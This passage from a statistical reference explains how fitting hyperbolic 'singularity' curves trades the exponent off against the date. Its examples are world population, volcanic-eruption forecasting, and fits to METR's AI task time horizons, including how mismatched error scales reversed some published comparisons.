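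Yakovenko cites exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 from their table as results for world population, with the date fixed at 2030, 2040 and 2050. In the table, these exponents belong to an index of world *stock prices*, and the dates are 2040, 2050 and 2060 (the last is printed as 2050, evidently a misprint). The table has no exponents for population. The regressions on Taagepera's averages give population exponents of 0.87, 0.90 and 0.94 for 2030, 2040 and 2050. These are also fairly near 1, but they rise much more slowly with the date than the exponents in the table.

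### What an exponent near 1 shows

An exponent near 1 suggests that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the population, which rules out steady exponential growth over the period. It is much weaker evidence about the date, because every date from 2010 to 2050 in the table above gives an exponent between 0.79 and 0.94. Someone who believed in one of those dates could hold it fixed in the regression, find an exponent near 1, and take that as support for the date.

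The stock indices in Johansen and Sornette's table also show the exponent and the date compensating for each other. They fitted six indices at three dates each, and call the resulting exponent of about 1 remarkably consistent. The 18 exponents range from 0.68 to 1.40. An exponent of exactly 1 gives a date of about 2033 for the S&P, 2047 to 2050 for four regional and world indices, and 2076 for the Dow Jones (interpolated or extrapolated for this reference).

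Free fits to world population do not consistently give an exponent of 1 either. Taagepera fits the years 400 to 1900 and gets k = 0.70 with a singularity in 1980. Von Foerster and colleagues get 0.99 and 2026.87, and the free fits just described have exponents of 1.9 and 2.13 with dates of 2078 and 2095. The fits use different time spans and methods, but again each later date comes with a larger exponent. Taagepera argues that fits running past 1900 overestimate both the exponent and the date, because growth had already begun to fall behind the older pattern.

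### Should the exponent be set to 1?

Many analysts avoid the problem by setting k = 1 in advance, which leaves only two parameters and makes the reciprocal plot usable. It is also sensible to add a parameter only when the data justify it. Yakovenko argues on these grounds that exponents within 12 to 14 percent of 1 are consistent with a simple hyperbola, given the scatter of the data, and do not justify a more general power law. His evidence is the misread table, but the same argument could be made about population. However, a difference of 0.13 may be small for an exponent and still move the singularity date by ten years, as it does in that table.

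A better reason for k = 1 would be a mechanism that produces it. In Yakovenko's version, a quantity F stands for knowledge, technology and infrastructure. The population's growth rate is proportional to F, and F grows in proportion both to itself and to the number of people. Combining the two equations gives

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

The solution is the function he fitted to the population record, with the same constants T and C, and it ends as a simple hyperbola.

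Taagepera starts from a more general pair of equations, in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to N^m. The exponent k is then 1/m. If only the number of innovators matters, m and k are both 1. If exchanges among innovators also matter, m should be larger and k smaller. His fitted k of 0.70 corresponds to m = 1.43. He says that setting m to 1 "restricts fitting options needlessly".

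Kremer's model also gives k = 1, and it depends on an equally specific assumption. In Johansen and Sornette's description, people live at subsistence level, output depends on technology and labor, and new knowledge is proportional to population times existing knowledge. If ideas get harder to find, new knowledge might instead be proportional to population times the square root of existing knowledge. In that case, if output is proportional to the two-thirds power of the product of technology and labor, k becomes 4/3 (calculation made for this reference). By the rule, with growth at 1.4 percent, this moves the singularity 24 years later. Nobody knows the history of ideas well enough to choose between the two assumptions about new knowledge.

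Setting k = 1 is an assumption, and the date is precise because of it. That precision is justified if there is good independent evidence for the mechanism behind k = 1. Without such evidence, a narrow error bar from a k = 1 fit leaves out uncertainty about k, which may be the largest source of uncertainty in the date.

Yakovenko accepts that singularity dates of 2040 and 2050 allow decent fits up to the year 2000, but further defends his own date of 2030 by saying that only it can also accommodate the slowdown since then. To fit the slowdown, he replaces the time remaining with √((t* − t)² + τ²), where τ is a constant number of years, so that the population peaks at t* instead of becoming infinite. This formula always lies below the pure hyperbola, so the hyperbola has to run slightly above the observed population, which pushes its singularity earlier. The preference for 2030 therefore depends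 on how he chose to round off the curve, and a different rounding could favor another date.

### The errors in the 1960 article

Von Foerster and colleagues gave errors of ±5.50 years on the date and ±0.009 on the exponent. They did not explain what these errors mean, but we can test whether they can both allow for the trade-off between the date and the exponent.

If all the parameters vary together in the fit, a date 5.50 years later must come with a larger exponent. The exponent would shift by 0.020 at the slower rate found in the regressions above, 0.0037 per year, or by 0.079 if the curve had to match the growth rate in 1958. Either way, an uncertainty of 5.50 years in the date implies an uncertainty in the exponent of at least twice the published ±0.009 (calculations made for this reference), so the two errors cannot both be right for such a fit.

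The error on the exponent seems to have been computed with the date held fixed. For 24 points with a 7 percent scatter, spread over time roughly as Taagepera's are, the standard error of the slope at a fixed date is about 0.013. Scientists of the period often quoted the "probable error" instead, which gives a range with an even chance of containing the true value. It is about two-thirds as large as the standard error, so here it would be 0.009. The match with the reported error could be a coincidence, since the calculation uses a different set of years.

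It is less clear whether the ±5.50 years allows for changes in the exponent. If it does not, the proper error on the date is larger still. In any case, the published ±0.009 is not evidence that only a simple hyperbola fits the 1960 data. With an error of 0.020 or more, 0.990 would still be close to 1, but the range of exponents would be wider than the article suggests.

### Adding a constant

Some analysts add a constant, A, to the equation:

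N = A + C/(t* − t)^k

The formula for the date then becomes

t* = t + (k/g)(1 − A/N)

A negative constant moves the date later and a positive one moves it earlier. The effect is largest when N is small.

Yakovenko's curve for 1700 to 2000 contains such a constant, although it is not obvious from his formula. Near the singularity, his function is approximately C/(t* − t) minus 0.22 billion people. The negative constant is a by-product of using one function for both exponential and hyperbolic growth and does not represent an actual population.

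Two-point fits from the MAA table show how much the constant can move the date. With k = 1 and no constant, the populations in 1800 and 1900 give a singularity in 2029. With a constant of −0.22 billion, they give 2061. For 1950 and 1960, the same change moves the date only from 2012 to 2016 (calculations made for this reference).

The constant also changes the meaning of k = 1. On a pure hyperbola, the growth rate times the time remaining equals k, so it should always be 1. On Yakovenko's curve it is 1.30 in 1700 and falls to 1.06 by 1960 (calculations made for this reference). His curve behaves like a hyperbola with k = 1 only near its end, and in the eighteenth century it behaves like one with a larger exponent.

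Johansen and Sornette included a constant because they could not tell in advance whether the power of the time remaining would be positive or negative. For world population the constant came out near zero. For the logarithm of US stock prices, it mattered enormously:

| | Early draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, A | 9.94 | about −14 |
| Singularity date, t* | 2000.4 | 2068 |
| Typical misfit | 0.294 | 0.307 |

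In the draft, the fitted power of the time remaining is positive, so the curve does not go to infinity. The logarithm of the index reaches 9.94 at t*, an index of about 21,000, and only its growth rate becomes infinite. The draft rejects 2000.4 as not credible because it is so close to the last data point, and notes that simple power-law fits to very noisy data are notoriously unreliable for locating singularities. That judgment is reasonable, but the rejected fit has the smaller misfit of the two. With a free constant, the fit alone could not determine whether or when the curve would go to infinity.

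### Reporting the trade-off

The usual way to find a date with a log-log plot is trial and error. Smith and Moore's teaching module *World Population Growth* has students try different values of t* until the plot is as straight as possible. This gives one date and one exponent, but most of the information about how tightly the data constrain either one is in the rejected trials.

An analyst should therefore keep the trials and report them in two ways. The first is the exponent at several fixed dates, as in the table for 2000 to 2050. The second is the date at several fixed exponents. For this, hold k constant, vary t* and C until the misfit is smallest, and repeat with another k. Taagepera's averages for 400 to 1970 give the following dates (calculations made for this reference):

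| Exponent fixed at | Date, t* | Typical misfit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2011 | 6.5% |
| 0.9 | 2033 | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 2060 | 11.6% |

The best free fit gives a date of about 2003, with k near 0.76 and a typical misfit of 6.2 percent. The two tables do not match exactly because, with scattered data, finding the best exponent for a fixed date gives a slightly different result from finding the best date for a fixed exponent. For example, fixing the date at 2050 gives an exponent of 0.94, but fixing the exponent at 0.94 gives a date in the early 2040s.

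Both tables should use the same span and the same measure of misfit, and the analyst should state whether the equation includes a constant. If there is a theoretical reason to prefer a particular exponent, its row can be the main result, but the neighboring rows should be reported with it. For these data, anyone who quotes 2060 because they prefer k = 1 on theoretical grounds should add that k = 0.9 fits better and gives a date 27 years earlier.

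## Choosing which errors to minimise and which rival curves to test

To find the best-fitting curve, an analyst first has to decide how to measure misfit. For a hyperbola, the usual choices are the difference between the data and the curve in N, in log N, or in 1/N. All three would give the same date if the data lay exactly on a hyperbola, but with real data the dates can be decades apart. The choice also matters when comparing the hyperbola with a rival curve, because an analyst who measures misfit differently for each can easily pick the wrong one.

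### Values, logarithms and reciprocals

Suppose a population figure is wrong by a small fraction f, such as 0.1 for 10 percent. The misfit this causes depends on the quantity in the regression:

| Regression on | Misfit from a fractional error f | Squared misfit is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Values, N | fN | f²N² |
| Logarithms, log N | about f | f² |
| Reciprocals, 1/N | about f/N | f²/N² |

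The MAA table gives a population of 200 million in the year 1000 and 2,517 million in 1950, about 12.6 times as many. Least-squares regression squares the errors, so in a fit to reciprocals, a 10 percent error in the earlier figure counts about 160 times (12.6 squared) as much as a 10 percent error in the later one. A fit to the values themselves reverses this weighting, and in a fit to logarithms, the two errors count equally.

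To see what this does to the date, take the populations for 1000, 1650, 1800, 1900 and 1950 and fit them with k = 1. The first column of dates uses the MAA figure for 1000, and the second replaces it with the 265 million from McEvedy and Jones's atlas (calculations made for this reference):

| Regression on | 200 million in 1000 | 265 million in 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 2035 | 2037 |
| Logarithms | 2032 | 2051 |
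| Reciprocals | 2029 | 2102 |

The five MAA figures happen to lie close to a simple hyperbola, so the regression methods give nearly the same singularity date. But changing the guessed figure for the year 1000 moves that date by two years in one regression and by 73 years in another.

Ordinary least squares works best when the errors are about equally large at every date, on whatever scale the regression uses. A regression on values suits errors of the same number of people, and a regression on logarithms suits errors of the same percentage. A regression on reciprocals suits percentage errors that grow in proportion to N. The 1950 population would have to be 12.6 times as uncertain, in percentage terms, as the population in 1000, which is absurd. (The assumption could hold for a series that someone measures as a waiting time and then inverts, if every waiting time has the same error in years.)

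The spread of published estimates gives a rough check on this choice. In *Historical Estimates of World Population*, the range for 1000 is 0.6 times as wide as the range for 1950 in people, 5 times as wide in logarithms and 41 times as wide in reciprocals (calculations made for this reference). The range is most nearly constant in people, which seems to favor fitting the values themselves. But the gaps between data and curve also include real departures from the curve, and these favor logarithms, because an epidemic kills a share of the population, not a fixed number of people. For population, fitting either values or logarithms is defensible, but a plain regression on reciprocals is not.

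The reciprocal plot is still a good way to look at the data. An analyst who wants to keep the straight-line fit can multiply each squared misfit by N² before summing, which gives nearly the same result as a regression on logarithms.

### The inverse-rate method for eruptions and rock failure

Volcanologists and engineers use the same reciprocal line to forecast eruptions and landslides, and they can later check those forecasts against what happened. Before many of these events, the ground deforms faster and faster, or small earthquakes become more and more frequent. In 1988 the geologist Barry Voight proposed a law for this acceleration. It is the same law that produces hyperbolic growth, with the rate of deformation or of earthquakes in place of population, and t* is the estimated time when the rock breaks or the eruption starts.

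Voight's failure forecast method raises the rate to the power −1/k, fits a straight line by ordinary least squares and forecasts failure on the date the line reaches zero. Since k is commonly close to 1, the line is usually fitted to the reciprocal of the rate. Researchers had applied the method to volcanoes, landslides and laboratory samples for two decades, mostly after the event, before Bell, Naylor and colleagues formally evaluated its forecasts in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena* (2011).

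They began with simulations, where they knew the true failure date. They generated 200 records of deformation with k = 0.8, a failure on day 1,000 and a little random noise, and then forecast the failure repeatedly as each record grew longer. Throughout the last third of the period before failure, the inverse-rate line put the failure too early in all 200 simulations. In a larger test with 1,000 simulated sequences, they compared forecasts made after 750, 850 and 950 days. The later forecasts scattered less but were still too early on average.

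A small example suggests why (calculation made for this reference). Suppose the true rate is 1 on day 0 and 5 on day 80, so that with k = 1 the failure comes on day 100. Each measurement is off by 0.4, half the time upwards and half the time downwards. On day 0 the measured rates are 0.6 and 1.4. Their reciprocals, 1.67 and 0.71, average 1.19, although the true reciprocal is 1. On day 80 the same error raises the average reciprocal only from 0.2 to 0.201. A line through the two averages therefore falls too steeply and reaches zero on day 96, about four days early. Taking reciprocals turns errors that average to zero into an upward bias, which is largest where the rate is small.

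Bell and colleagues' remedy is a generalized linear model, a regression that fits the curve to the rates themselves and lets the analyst specify the type of error. They assumed Gaussian (bell-curve) errors for deformation and, for earthquakes, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. Counts are especially awkward for the older method because a day without earthquakes has an infinite reciprocal, so to use it they had to group the earthquakes into ten time bins. On the simulated sequences, the new method's average error was close to zero and its forecasts were much less scattered than the older method's.

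The new method also did better on real data. In two experiments where samples of Darley Dale sandstone slowly deformed under load until they broke, its forecasts of the failure time were more accurate and more precise. Before the September 1989 eruption of Mount Etna, both methods gave dates that were too early, but the new method's were much closer. The inverse-rate line routinely gave an eruption time that had already passed when the forecast was made.

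These tests gave both methods some advantage because Bell and colleagues supplied the exponent in advance. For one of the sandstone samples, they had estimated it from the whole record, including the failure, and a forecaster working in real time would not have that data. Bell and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the wrong assumption about errors, not to Voight's law, so their result is evidence against a way of fitting hyperbolas but does not show whether a given series is hyperbolic.

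### AI time horizons and the fits of August 2025

The choice of which errors to minimise can change which curve appears to fit best. This happened with a measure of AI progress from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between a second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and had AI models attempt each one about eight times. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating its chance of success to the time a task takes people. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is one half. It measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model takes.

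GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential curve by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. They estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A horizon, unlike a population, could in principle be infinite. Kwa and colleagues note that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon, meaning its success rate would stay above 50% however long the task. A hyperbola is therefore a less strange candidate for horizons than for population.

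In August 2025, after METR had measured GPT-5, a user of the forum LessWrong tried one. Valentin2026 (2025), in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, fitted the horizons with five fixed exponents:

| Exponent, k | Singularity date, t* | Time from a one-month horizon to t* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 4 months |
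| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

Each extra unit of k delays the date by about six months, the trade-off described in the previous section. The misfit kept shrinking as k rose, but Valentin2026 capped k at 3 because exponents in physical systems are usually of order 1 and because an AI able to do month-long tasks should be only a few months from doing tasks of any length. The date for k = 3 is two days after von Foerster's Friday, which Valentin2026 presents as a funny coincidence.

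The apparent evidence for a hyperbola was its smaller error. With k = 2, the total squared error was 0.2088, against 1.2915 for an exponential. Another user, gjm, read the published code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared the squared errors in the horizons. The exponential had to compete on a measure that only the hyperbola had been trying to minimise. When gjm fitted both curves the same way, the ranking reversed:

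| | Fitted to values | Fitted to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.1067 | 1.2915 |
| Hyperbola | 0.2088 | about 6.9 |

The exponential has the smaller error in both columns. The original comparison had set the lower left cell against the upper right one. Valentin2026 checked, replied that gjm was completely right, and put a correction at the top of the post. (In a first comment gjm gave the hyperbola's error as 0.141, which would still have left the exponential ahead.)

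### Why the scale matters so much for horizons

Horizons vary far more than populations do, so a regression on values weights them far more unevenly. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is about 4,100 times GPT-2's, so a 10 percent error in it counts about 17 million times as much as a 10 percent error in GPT-2's (calculation made for this reference). In effect, the fit uses only the last few models. The exponential that gjm fitted to values doubles every 4.5 months, which describes growth in 2024 and 2025. METR's line through the logarithms gives a doubling time of about seven months, averaged over six years.

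The newest models also have the most uncertain horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. A regression on values would give this point more weight than all the 2025 models together, although nobody knows the horizon to within a factor of two.

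Logarithms have another advantage here. If METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, and the line through the logarithms would move down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested several errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. (One bias remains untested: METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks.)

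What distinguishes a hyperbola from an exponential is that a single curve has to cover both a slow start and a fast finish. A fair test must therefore give the early models some weight. One can draw each curve through just two points, GPT-2 and o3, and see what it implies for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The curves give the following (calculations made for this reference):

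| Curve through GPT-2 and o3 | Singularity date, t* | Implied horizon of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | none | 7 minutes |
| Hyperbola, k = 5 | October 2026 | 1.5 minutes |
| Hyperbola, k = 3 | September 2025 | 35 seconds |
| Hyperbola, k = 1 | April 2025, less than a day after o3 | 6 seconds |

The simple hyperbola is wrong by a factor of 40. For it to rise 3,300-fold in six years, most of the increase must come in the last few days. Larger exponents fit better because they make the curve more like an exponential. METR compared the curves on all the models in its data from 2019 to March 2025 and also found that the exponential fit much better (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

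### A sigmoid with the same problem

Six months later, the same mismatch of errors produced an argument for the opposite conclusion. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, such as the logistic curve, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. The fit put the inflection point, where growth is fastest, at 6 June 2025, which was already in the past. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential.

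Again, the sigmoid was fitted to values and the exponential to logarithms, and the comparison used values. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair. In the August 2025 data, refitting the exponential to values cut its error by a factor of 12. The same cut here would reduce the exponential's error from 339.93 to about 28, practically level with the sigmoid's. Because the data are not identical, this only suggests that most of the sigmoid's advantage came from how the two curves were fitted.

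They also fitted a more elaborate curve, the product of two sigmoids, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for its reasoning ability. They argue that separate technologies can grow fast one after another, so that the total looks exponential until no new one arrives. This is plausible, and it could describe other long growth trends too. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to pass its own in June 2026. They present this as a hypothesis worth considering and accept that continued exponential growth is also plausible.

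The simple sigmoid has since failed. It levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling must be below about 4.6 hours (calculation made for this reference). In December 2025, METR published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. That estimate is uncertain and only slightly above the ceiling, but even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

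METR gives a more general reason to distrust such fits. The left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so when the data cover only that side, small changes in the data can change the fitted ceiling enormously. The fitted singularity date of a hyperbola with a large exponent can be just as sensitive, because the early part of that curve also looks exponential.

### Can the horizons tell the curves apart?

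You can avoid choosing between values and logarithms by fitting the original successes and failures instead of the horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does this with a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it using the data. As in Bell and colleagues' method for volcanoes, the assumption about errors then applies to the observations themselves, which here record whether a model completed a task.

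The analysis compares four shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four fit about equally well, but they lead to different forecasts:

| Shape | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law (accelerating) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
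| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The "power law" in this table is a flexible curve for ability and has no singularity. The analysis also included a model with a singularity at a finite date, but fitting barely changed the range of dates assumed beforehand, so any singularity date from such a model would have come from the assumptions.

Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the analysis used only recent models and that some of the curves would fit the record since 2019 badly. He guessed that an exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. A second run with all the models still found little difference in how well the curves fit. It also showed a kink that no single smooth curve captured well.

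This kink suggests testing an exponential whose growth rate changes once, a rival curve that neither side of the August 2025 dispute had tried. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 figures, puts growth at about 3-fold a year before 2024 and 10-fold since. It forecasts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, takes up a large share of computing budgets. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tested several measures of progress for such a break and found acceleration in three, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically.

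Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, roughly half the original seven months. Both a hyperbola and a single kink would produce a fall like this, but after a kink the doubling time stays constant, whereas on a hyperbola it keeps shrinking. With k = 1, a doubling that took seven months would leave only seven months until the singularity, and the horizons have not followed that curve. With a larger k, the doubling time shrinks more gradually, which makes a hyperbola much harder to distinguish from a kink with only a few years of data.

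Another problem is that task length is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the success rates of 26 AI models and found that it hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizon growth would appear to speed up as models passed through the easy range, even if their ability grew steadily. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend, but a test for a hyperbola depends on small changes in the growth rate, which this unevenness can imitate.

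### Horizons relative to human reliability

A singularity is more likely to show up if the horizon is defined differently. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also fail more often on longer tasks. METR's human testers had a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's. The post therefore defines a model's horizon as the task length up to which the model is more reliable than those testers. For GPT-5, this was about four and a half hours.

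The definition has a natural route to infinity. For both people and models, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) follow a straight line against the logarithm of task length:

log-odds = α + β log(length)

Here α is the height of the line and β is its slope, which is negative because longer tasks are harder. Setting the model's line equal to the human one gives the length at which they cross:

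log H = (α − α_h)/(β_h − β)

H is the horizon relative to humans, and α_h and β_h are the human values. If the model's slope reaches the human slope, the denominator becomes zero and H becomes infinite. This requires only that the model's success rate fall no faster with task length than a person's. METR's usual 50 percent horizon would become infinite in this way only if the model's success rate stopped falling with length.

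Relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the same models' 50 percent horizons doubled every 6.8 months. The post compared a hyperbola and an exponential using Akaike weights, which add up to 1 and are higher for curves that fit closely with few parameters. The hyperbola's weight was 0.99 for the relative horizons and 0.45 for the 50 percent horizons. Its singularity date for the relative horizons was 2 September 2026. That date assumed that people succeed on 22 percent of 16-hour tasks, as METR's testers did. If people were more reliable on the longest tasks, the date moved to 28 December 2026 with a 50 percent success rate and to 16 April 2027 with 80 percent.

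The Akaike weights are weak evidence because they leave out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the post warns that they are sensitive to which models are included. The theory also supports a different equation from the one in the fit. As a commenter noticed, if the slope improves steadily, the *logarithm* of H follows a hyperbola, so H climbs far more steeply than C/(t* − t)^k. Extrapolating the slope directly puts the crossing around 2029, although the slopes are very noisy. An argument that the horizon will become infinite at some point is therefore a poor reason to trust the date from this fit.

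Claude Opus 4.5's result shows how unstable the relative horizon is near its singularity. The model's slope was −0.40, close to the human −0.38, and its relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for the previous leading model. If the slopes had differed by 0.04 instead of 0.02, with everything else the same, the horizon would have been about 15 months (calculation made for this reference). Measured against the hypothetical testers who succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 36 minutes.

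The post attributes the 444 billion figure to weak human results and does not take it literally. METR had already said its testers had too little incentive to finish the long tasks. On tasks of that length, the fitted curves for Claude and for people both give success rates close to zero, so an infinite horizon would mean only that Claude fails slightly less often than people do.

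## Putting an error bar on the date

Least squares gives a best-fitting date for any series, even one with almost no information about when its curve would reach infinity. Filimonov and Sornette (2011) note in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model* that the usual procedures for fitting a formula for stock-market bubbles always produce some result, so getting a result is no reason to trust it. To judge a date, an analyst has to know how much worse other dates fit.

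### Profiling the date

An analyst fixes the singularity date at a candidate value, refits the exponent and the scale constant, and records the smallest misfit. The analyst then moves the date by a few years and repeats the process. The resulting list of misfits is the profile of the fit. Filimonov and Sornette proposed this method for the seven-parameter bubble formula, partly because computer searches over many parameters at once kept getting stuck at false minima.

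The table below, calculated for this reference, profiles a fit to eight world populations from the MAA table, for 1000, 1650, 1800, 1900, 1910, 1920, 1950 and 1960. The fit uses logarithms and a free exponent.

| Candidate date | Exponent, k | Typical misfit | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.90 | 4.1% | less than 0.001 |
| 2020 | 0.95 | 2.5% | 0.03 |
| 2030 | 1.00 | 1.6% | 0.91 |
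| 2040 | 1.05 | 2.0% | 0.17 |
| 2050 | 1.09 | 2.9% | 0.01 |

The best date is 2032. The last column turns each misfit into a likelihood relative to that of the best date:

R = (S_min/S)^(n/2)

S is the sum of squared misfits at the candidate date, S_min is the smallest such sum at any date, and n is the number of observations. R is how probable the data would be under the candidate date, divided by how probable they would be under the best-fitting date, assuming that the misfits are independent and follow a bell curve. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, keep every date with R above 0.05. Here, that gives an interval from 2021 to 2044.

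The cutoff is a convention. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested calling a value implausible when the best value was more than 15 times as likely, which means an R below about 0.07. In a large, well-behaved sample, a 95 percent confidence interval corresponds to a cutoff of about 0.15. For small samples, a common choice is to keep every date at which

S < S_min × (1 + F/(n − p))

where p is the number of fitted parameters and F comes from a standard statistical table. With eight observations and three parameters, F is 6.6 and the interval is 2020 to 2045.

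### Why the interval is lopsided

The date must be later than the last observation, because otherwise the curve would already have reached infinity, but the date has no upper limit. The formula t* = t + k/g, with k = 1 and a final growth rate of 1.4 percent, puts the singularity 71 years ahead. If the true rate could be 0.6 percentage points higher or lower, the singularity is between 50 and 125 years ahead, which is 21 years earlier or 54 years later than the central estimate (calculations made for this reference). Because equal errors in the growth rate give unequal errors in the date, a symmetric "plus or minus" describes the uncertainty badly unless the error is small.

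Sometimes the interval has no upper end, because the fitted curve approaches an exponential as the singularity moves later and the exponent grows in proportion. Let T be the time from the middle of the data to the singularity, and u the number of years since that middle. The curve is proportional to (1 − u/T)^(−k). If k = gT, it approaches e^(gu), an exponential with growth rate g, as T increases. The profile therefore levels off at the misfit of the best exponential, and if that misfit is within the cutoff, the interval extends to infinity.

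The upper end of the interval therefore depends on how well an exponential fits the data compared with a hyperbola. For the eight populations, the best exponential has a typical misfit of 29 percent (calculation made for this reference), so the data easily rule it out. An exponential fitted the AI time horizons of August 2025 better than a hyperbola did, so their interval has no upper end.

### Five AI metrics and one date

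A half-joking blog post by Cam Pedersen from February 2026, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, is a good case to learn from because it shows most of its own weaknesses. Pedersen collected five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
- the number of AI papers about "emergent" behavior in the previous 12 months
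- the share of code written by AI, using figures for the coding assistant Copilot

Pedersen fitted A + C/(t* − t), with k = 1, to each of the five series. Each series had its own constants A and C, but all five shared the same date, t*.

The first attempt minimised the total misfit of all five series, and the best date was always at infinity. A computer can search only a finite range, so it reported the latest date it was allowed to try. The algebra explains why. With T and u as before,

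C/(T − u) = C/T + Cu/T² + Cu²/T³ + …

If C grows in proportion to T², the second term stays the same size and the later terms shrink toward zero. The first term becomes huge, but A can cancel it. A hyperbola with a very distant date and a free constant is therefore almost a straight line, and a straight line was the best fit for four of the five series.

Pedersen then profiled each series separately and looked for a date at which R² peaked. Only the count of papers about emergence had such a peak. It fell on Tuesday, 18 July 2034, a date the post states to the millisecond, with a countdown.

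Dropping one series at a time shows that the date depends only on the paper count. Without it, the date jumps to the edge of the search range, while removing any other series leaves the date unchanged. The Copilot series has only two points, so a curve with two free constants passes through both whatever the date. This result follows from the method, since only a series with a peak could contribute a date, but someone who saw only the headline would reasonably assume that five measures agreed.

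A reader soon pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen fixed them and reran the fit, and the date was the same to the millisecond. It didn't change because those scores had no influence on it, so its stability was no reason to trust the estimate more.

The peak itself is weak evidence. If a series is really a straight line with random noise, the noise will bend it slightly upwards about half the time, and a slight upward bend is enough to produce a peak at a finite date. If all four series with more than two points were noisy straight lines, at least one would have a peak about 94 percent of the time (calculated for this reference). The useful test is whether the best hyperbola fits significantly better than a line. Pedersen computed a 95 percent interval by profiling the date with an F cutoff, but such an interval does not account for picking one series out of five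 because it had a peak.

The post acknowledges most of this, concluding that the capability measures are improving along straight lines and that only human excitement is accelerating. Even that conclusion is too favorable to the fit, because Pedersen first transformed two of the five measures, inverting the release intervals and taking the logarithm of tokens per dollar. The logarithm turns steady exponential growth into a straight line.

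### Misfits that persist

Ordinary standard errors and the formula for R assume that each misfit is independent of the one before, which is rarely true of historical series. An epidemic that kills a tenth of the population leaves it below the curve for decades, so if the series has a figure for every decade, a single event puts several points in a row below the curve.

If a fraction ρ of each misfit carries over to the next observation, n observations contain roughly as much information as

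n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. This formula is for estimating an average, but it is a fair guide for a slowly changing curve. With ρ = 0.8, the data are worth a ninth of their apparent number, and the true standard error is three times the reported one.

Even an interval that correctly allows for persistence leaves out the uncertainty from the analyst's choices. In the eight-point population fit, replacing the 200 million for the year 1000 with the atlas's 265 million moves the best date from 2032 to 2007, and the interval from 2021–2044 to 1992–2028 (calculations made for this reference). Neither interval contains the other's best date. The same substitution made the date 19 years later in the earlier five-point regression on logarithms, where k was fixed at 1. With k free, the higher ancient figure lowers the exponent and makes the date earlier. A reported interval depends on the series,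 the span and the treatment of the exponent all being right, so the analyst has to vary them separately and show how the results change.

### How loosely bubbles pin their critical date

Finance has the most detailed measurements of this problem, because analysts have thousands of daily prices and soon find out when a bubble ended. In the usual formula, the price accelerates towards a critical date while oscillating faster and faster. The price stays finite, but its growth rate goes to infinity. The critical date corresponds to t* and is supposed to be the most likely time for a crash.

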